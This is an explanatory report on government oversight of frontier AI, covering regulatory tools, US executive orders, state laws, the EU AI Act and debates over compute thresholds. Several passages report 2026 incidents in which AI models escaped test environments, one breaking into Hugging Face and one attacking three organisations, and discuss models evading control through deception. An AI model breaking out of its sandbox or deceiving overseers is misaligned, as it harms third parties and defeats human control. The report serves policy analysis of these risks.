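# Government Oversight of AI for Public Safety and the Design of a National Regime

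## What is government oversight of AI for public safety, and why is it debated now?

Government oversight of AI for public safety is the laws, agencies and procedures a state uses to try to keep the most capable AI systems from causing mass deaths, major cyberattacks or a loss of human control. It is a narrow part of AI policy. It most resembles the regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, where officials also have to judge a complicated product that the manufacturer understands better than they do. As of early December 2026, the United States, home to several of the leading developers, has no general federal statute of this kind, and Congress has several competing proposals before it.

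The products at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single model can write software, answer questions in biology and operate other programs. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers often use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so theft of weights comes up in nearly every discussion of AI oversight.

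### The harms in view

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, contains the clearest early list of harms in US policy. It defined a class of models by the dangers they could pose, and gave three examples. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception or concealment. The first two dangers usually involve a person with bad intentions, but loss of control can happen without one, because it covers any situation in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user. It stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when models under test entered the systems of outside companies.

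More recent drafting adds a threshold for the scale of harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the bills now before Congress, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, the definition would cover an attack on a power grid that caused more than $1 billion in damage, but not ten thousand separate frauds that together cost the same amount.

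Privacy violations, discrimination by algorithms and job losses are also outside the subject. Executive Order 14110 covered them alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but Congress has mostly dealt with these issues separately. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on August 3, lists separate bills on civil rights, deepfakes, chatbots for children and AI in the workplace. The only enacted law on its list, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, concerns sexual images published without the consent of the person shown.

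The two groups are separated because they call for different mechanisms, not because one matters more. A rejected job applicant can go to court afterwards, and a judge can examine that one decision and award damages. Nobody can undo the release of a pathogen, so oversight for public safety has to happen mostly before the harm occurs, based on evidence about what a model could do.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

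Governments already use a fairly standard set of tools on dangerous products. The table runs roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Tool | What the government does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Requires a firm to publish set facts about its product or its safety procedures | Food makers print ingredients and nutrition facts on the package |
| Incident reporting | Requires a firm to tell an agency promptly when something has gone wrong | US aircraft operators notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents |
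| Testing | Tests the product itself, or requires the firm to do so | The US highway safety agency crashes new cars and publishes star ratings |
| Outside audit | Requires an independent party to check the firm's work and records | Outside accountants audit the yearly accounts of listed companies |
| Corrective order | Orders a firm to fix a named fault | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues directives that oblige aircraft owners to repair a defect |
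| Licensing | Forbids an activity until an agency has permitted it | No company may sell a new drug in the United States before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it |
| Emergency order | Suspends or restricts a product at once because of imminent danger | The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes |

The ordering is only approximate for the two strongest powers, emergency orders and licensing. An emergency order is more drastic, but it applies to one product and the government must justify it. Licensing applies to every product, including harmless ones, and puts the burden of proof on the firm. A legislature can adopt either without the other, and much of the disagreement among current US proposals is over which to choose.

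The tools also depend on one another. An agency that receives no incident reports or test results has little evidence to support an emergency order, and a court may well overturn one based on a hunch. Tests and audits also need a standard to measure against. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives outside checkers three jobs: verifying that developers comply with set standards, making sure that specific systems are safe, and auditing a company's overall safety practices. Without a standard, checkers cannot do the first job, and the second depends on their own opinion of what counts as safe.

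A tool's place in the table does not show whether it is compulsory. Testing is in the middle of the table, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models for the US government, works by agreement with developers, who can decline testing.

### The case for state action

Economists would point out that firms tend to underspend on safeguards that mostly protect other people. A developer that spends an extra $100 million on safeguards pays the whole sum, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise have died in an attack or lost power for a week. The risk of lawsuits and reputational harm corrects some of this underspending. But the damages from a large epidemic would exceed what almost any firm could pay. Liability is therefore least effective at preventing the events that the FRONTIER Act's definition describes.

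Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer finds that its safeguards need two more months of work. If it waits and its rivals do not, it loses customers and perhaps its lead, and risky models reach the public anyway. Every developer might prefer that all of them wait, but none can make that happen alone. A rule that binds all of them removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting. This argument applies only among developers the rule covers, which is why foreign developers come up in almost every debate about it.

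The dangers of an AI model are also harder for the public to see than a car's faults or a factory's smoke. Ordinary people can't tell whether a model would help someone to culture a virus, and outsiders can't see models that a company uses only internally. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what these models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. These groups are campaigners, and "no meaningful insight" is an overstatement, since CAISI tests some models before release. Their point about voluntary transparency is harder to dispute, because a developer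 that chooses to grant access can also withhold it.

When presenting a bill in November, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

### The case against it

The basic objection is that officials know less than the companies they would oversee, which have the engineers, the test results and the unreleased models. An agency that cannot judge a model for itself will either block useful products out of caution or approve whatever the developer recommends. Even supporters of testing see the second danger. In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit on machine learning security, said he feared that companies would end up overseeing themselves, since government evaluations depend on the developers' cooperation.

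AI rules also become outdated quickly. In Executive Order 14110, the 10^26 threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. The order also gave the department 270 days to produce testing guidelines, but it lasted less than fifteen months. Legislators drafting new bills in 2026 were still using the same number, though models and training methods had changed considerably.

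Other critics worry more about motive than ignorance. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, warned in the same Fortune article that whichever administration controls evaluations could use them as a political tool. That fear is hard to dismiss because a firm under review may be in open dispute with the government, as Anthropic was in early 2026 after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

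Each of these objections counts more against some tools than others. If officials know too little, that is a reason to doubt licensing, which requires them to judge every model correctly, and to favour disclosure and incident reporting, which would inform them. Because rules become outdated, there is a case for short statutes that leave the details to an agency, which can revise them faster than Congress can. But Chowdhury fears agencies with such wide discretion. Designs can give an agency more or less of it, but no current proposal avoids the trade-off between keeping rules up to date and limiting the agency's discretion.

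### Federal policy from 2023 to spring 2026

US policy began with voluntary commitments, which carried no penalties. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined in September.

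President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and it turned part of this into a duty. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies developing the covered models, or showing an intent to, had to report to the federal government on

- their current and planned training runs, and how they secured them;
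- who held the weights, and how the holders protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its flaws.

Until Commerce set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. In the terms of the table above, the order combined compulsory disclosure to the government with the results of the companies' own tests, but the reporting duty did not give the government power to stop a model.

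The Commerce Department also set up a US AI Safety Institute to evaluate models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute's first director left soon afterwards, and in June 2025 the administration renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". For months before spring 2026, the White House played down national security risks from AI and engaged with the issue mainly by trying to override state AI safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

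In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the administration's position changed within weeks. By early May, Goldman reported, CAISI had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process that would require developers to prove models safe before releasing them to the public, "just like an FDA drug". This resembled licensing, which the administration's advisers had attacked as a burden. The measures that followed were milder. Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary reviews in June, and a White House accord with developers added further pledges.

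The reversal is some evidence that a specific, recognisable danger moves policy in this area more than general arguments do. The general arguments for oversight were all available in January 2025. What changed was the arrival of a model with a specific ability that security officials could recognise as dangerous. They framed their response around cyberwarfare and infrastructure, with much less of the earlier concern about existential risk.

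### The proposals before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Congress has not enacted it.

The main effort in the House began in the first week of June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate before they introduce a bill. Obernolte said in a statement carried by Roll Call (2026) that he wanted comments to strengthen it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).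 The bill is H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology.

Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act in November 2026, without Obernolte. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that she had said the two were still talking.

The SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence, is newer. Jacobs, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer announced an outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). By December 4 they had turned it into a discussion draft. That same week, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues count SAFE, MONITOR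 and the revised FRONTIER Act as the three serious frontier bills now under discussion, and say only SAFE has sponsors from both parties.

Two developers have published their own designs. OpenAI issued "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", a blueprint for a federal framework, on June 2, 2026, and Khan (2026) has since reviewed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic has promoted its Advanced AI Framework to federal and state lawmakers since June. It also wrote the framework up as a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on October 16; Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) includes a spokesperson's confirmation. Safety advocates criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first'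 approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By October 20 Anthropic had said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

All of these sponsors can find some support in public opinion. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want the country to set safety guardrails for AI, and that 74 percent do not trust the leaders of AI companies. The question about guardrails was so broad that the answers show little about which ones people want. Respondents could have been thinking of a reporting rule or of the pause on advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

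The congressional calendar matters more in the short run. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control when the 120th Congress convenes in January 2027. Every bill the current Congress has not passed by then, including H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act, will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump keeps his veto, and overriding it takes two thirds of each chamber, so a bill he opposes would need many Republican votes too.

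## What are AI developers already required or pledged to do?

Frontier developers are already subject to binding laws and have also made voluntary promises. As of early December 2026, California, the European Union and China have binding laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government's arrangements for testing and checking frontier models are all voluntary, so a developer can leave them without breaking any law.

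### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law's starting date is January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Lawmakers in New York and Illinois then copied much of its text, so the three laws share the main definitions and most duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The bill places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

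All three laws define a catastrophe by the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. They also require a particular cause. The model must have

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- or evaded the control of its developer or user.

On a plain reading, this definition would not cover a criminal who used a model step by step to bring down a power grid, because a human would be directing the attack.

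Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, with facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including their thresholds for recognising dangerous abilities, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. About every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

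The statute's most important requirement is probably that large developers "comply with" the frameworks they publish. A developer that breaks its own framework violates state law. Before 2026, a company that quietly dropped a published safety commitment ran little legal risk.

But the company writes the framework itself. SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject, sets no minimum level of safety, and gives no official the power to reject a weak framework or hold back a model. The company can also loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have an incentive to make vague promises, since precise ones expose them to more legal risk.

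The penalties are small. Only California's attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish the short report and notify the state of serious incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

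Under SB 53, employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, and a developer may not punish them for it. Employees can enforce this protection themselves by suing, without relying on the attorney general. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

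New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York can tighten its regime without new legislation.

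The RAISE Act also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the statute requires the statement to list the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the office does not judge whether a model is safe. Developers share the cost of running the office, and those that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

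In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the act, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

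The auditor has to judge whether the company "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which mostly means publishing a framework and following it. A clean audit would therefore be good evidence that the company followed its framework, but little evidence of whether the framework was adequate.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
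| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| What those companies publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus the audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Company registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
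| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

For Illinois, the penalties and the phased start are confirmed by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

SB 53 has been in effect for eleven months, but there is little public evidence about whether it works. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised report on incidents until 2027. Outsiders can confirm that a company has published a framework but mostly can't tell whether the company follows it.

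The laws also do not require developers to report some events that many people would call serious. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If nobody was hurt, developers would have to report an event like that only if a model deceived its developer to evade monitoring, the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke it. European officials are now asking whether the incident broke their own, broader law.

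### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55,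 the provider of such a model must

- evaluate it, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

The EU's requirement to reduce risk goes beyond anything in the three state laws. California requires a developer to do what its own framework promises, while the EU requires it to reduce risk regardless of what it promised. EU officials can also disagree with the developer's view of how much reduction is enough.

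Article 55 does not explain how much testing is adequate, though. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills that gap. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

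Signing the code is voluntary, but a signatory can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, but it must still meet every duty in Article 55.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this with fines. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and it can seek access to the model, including its source code, to do so. It can also request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request.

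The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, several hundred times the state maximum for a single violation. Of the tools in the earlier table, the EU has adopted compulsory testing and corrective orders but not licensing.

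### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI models that escaped their test environments over the summer. OpenAI's models got out during cybersecurity evaluations and entered Hugging Face through a zero-day flaw, one the software's maker did not yet know about. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

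In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

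On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that officials wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

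A case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's scope.

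The Commission could answer that Article 55 obliges providers to deal with risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, which makes little sense if nothing before release counts. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption should also be weaker for any model already on sale in the EU when the company tested it, since its wording refers to activity before a model reaches the market. A further complication is that OpenAI's breach came in July, when the duties applied but the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun.

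The outcome matters beyond these two companies because developers test their models' most dangerous abilities internally, sometimes with safeguards switched off. If the exemption covers those tests completely, the Commission will have strong powers over models on sale but weak powers over internal testing, the stage at which both incidents occurred.

### China's filing and standards rules

China has the strictest control before release, though it did not grow out of concern about frontier models. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this works much like licensing, because officials can hold up a filing until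 they are satisfied. A document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and for a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. Much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. The filing rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they largely do not cover internal use. China's experience is evidence that a state can make developers test before release without stopping a large industry from growing, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system catches the dangers of a frontier model.

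### Executive Order 14409 and testing by agreement

The main federal measure in the United States is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cyber defence. It requires agencies to harden their own systems and sets up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. One section deals with access to new models.

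Under that section, a developer may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified process that measures the model's cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This seems intended to give defenders a head start. A hospital network or a utility, for instance, could use a powerful model to repair its software before attackers got access to it.

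The order has no procedure for delaying a release if the government dislikes what it finds. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, so agencies cannot use the order as the legal basis for licensing. The order does not bind Congress, and a later president could revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's.

Officials shelved an earlier draft of the executive order after people in the White House and industry objected, according to the accounting firm EY. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the signed version a minor win for the technology industry because it cut the preview period from 90 days to 30. But he wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that "the same general fears that a voluntary system will later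 become mandatory remain".

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They completed it by August but have not published it. The criteria are also classified, so outsiders can't tell which models qualified, which companies took part or what the government learned. Secrecy has a reasonable basis, because publishing the hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models specifically to pass them. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the system works.

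Its scope is also narrow. The classified criteria concern cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The agreements CAISI signed with developers in May are a separate channel for access before release, but they do not fully close the gap because they too are voluntary.

The United Kingdom has relied on the same approach for longer. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. It has no statutory power to demand access or to block a model. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but testing is still voluntary. Under this arrangement, developers can share sensitive material without fearing that the tester will fine them, and the institute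 can change its methods without new legislation. But the public has little protection against a developer that refuses access, or that grants too little time or too weak a version of the model for a meaningful test.

### The White House accord

The newest set of American promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026. Whereas the executive order deals with the government's access to models, the accord is about how developers govern themselves. It sets out four layers of checks:

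- internal controls, the company's own procedures for managing risk;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an external auditor;
- and a committee of the company's board.

Large banks have used a similar structure for years. The people who make loans are the first to manage the risk, a separate department checks their work, auditors review both, and a board committee hears about problems. The structure is sensible because an engineer under pressure to release a model is badly placed to decide whether its safeguards are good enough, and a board that hears only from that engineer's manager may never learn of doubts about them.

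But banks do this under supervisors who can inspect them and punish failures. The accord specifies no penalty or enforcer. Three of its four layers are inside the company, so much depends on the external auditor's independence and on how the board responds to bad news. If a developer dissolved its checking team, embarrassment would be the only consequence under the accord.

State law could provide a way to enforce the accord. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its internal governance and its use of outside assessors. If a developer wrote the accord's four layers into that framework, California's attorney general could sue when it failed to maintain them. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might apply to a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor. But no law requires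 a developer to include the accord in its framework, and a developer that did could later remove the pledges by publishing a revised framework with its reasons for the change.

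## Which models and companies should be covered?

A law that made these promises binding would first have to define which models and companies it covers. Industry and government have mostly agreed that the most advanced systems deserve their own legal category, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* noted in 2024. They have not agreed on its boundary. Lawmakers can base it on the computation used in training, what a model can do, how people use it, or the size or spending of the company behind it. Any of these boundaries will be somewhat arbitrary because most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp cut-off, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes about thresholds in general.

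### Training compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know roughly whether the rules will apply before they train a model. They have to plan the run and book the chips in advance, so legal duties can start before the model poses any danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that compute also correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model. It adds that the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which automatically exempts small developers. The burden is also narrow, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

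The arithmetic is simple for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the words or word fragments it reads. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to adjust the weights afterwards. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those active ones count.

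An illustrative model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations in the first stage of training, about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer might then add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. If this takes three times as many operations as the first stage, it adds 1.08 × 10^26 and brings the total to 1.44 × 10^26. The American threshold then covers the model only if the law counts later training, as California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both do. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covers the model either way.

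It isn't always clear which operations should count toward the threshold. Suppose the reinforcement learning had used only 6 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If an existing model of the same size had written 2 × 10^13 tokens of practice material, at two operations per parameter per token, including that work would add 8 × 10^24 and push the total over. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise the question of whether to include it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, and also ask whether to count failed runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. These questions can be settled, but states could settle them differently, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the answer that exempts it.

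Officials would also struggle to check the compute total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU and US regimes both rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical means of confirming them. Compute may still be relatively easy to verify in principle, as CSET says.

A deeper problem is that compute has become a weaker guide to ability. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could once use "scaling laws", the regular relationship between training resources and the resulting abilities, to predict roughly what a new model would do, as long as developers kept improving models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini beat many frontier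 models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Reasoning models improve when they get more computation during use, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to reach frontier ability below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. Its conclusion that compute is a useful first screen but a poor basis for a whole regime seems right.

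No technical finding supports any particular compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them name a threshold above which training would be banned, and those thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

### Measured capability

Capability thresholds cover a model if it has dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a pathogen, regardless of how it was developed. They would cover o1-mini if it were dangerous and exempt a huge but harmless model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already tie stronger safeguards to specified abilities in their safety frameworks. The classified cyber criteria under Executive Order 14409 are also a capability test. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should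 Too*, wants Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition of frontier AI based on dangerous abilities and to update it regularly.

Capability can trigger legal duties only late in development, though, because nobody can measure what a model can do until training is well under way. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this is when its abilities are hardest to establish. A developer might learn that it owed the government a safety plan only after it had built the model.

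They also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company is better off not looking. Since the public relies heavily on developers' own testing, this could leave everyone less informed than if there were no law. The objection is much weaker when a compute or spending rule already covers the company and requires it to test, and capability only decides which extra duties apply.

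A relative definition avoids some of the measurement problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This keeps the group small as technology advances. But a model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it may be two years behind the best and no longer meet the definition.

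### Type of use

Use-based rules apply where AI affects people, such as when a bank uses it to decide on a loan, and leave developers free to experiment. They work reasonably well for harms that a court or regulator can judge case by case, and much existing law already takes this form.

Rules on how AI is used are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A hospital that buys access to a model can't tell whether training gave the model a tendency to deceive, and a model that escapes during a test has no user at all. Use rules can also become very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions on jobs, credit and similar matters. It defined a decision so loosely that a small employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post.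 This was a drafting fault in one bill, but it illustrates that a use rule can reach many more people than a rule for a handful of developers.

### Company size and spending

Before Ball joined the White House science office, he and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company. Their sample text would cover any entity that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

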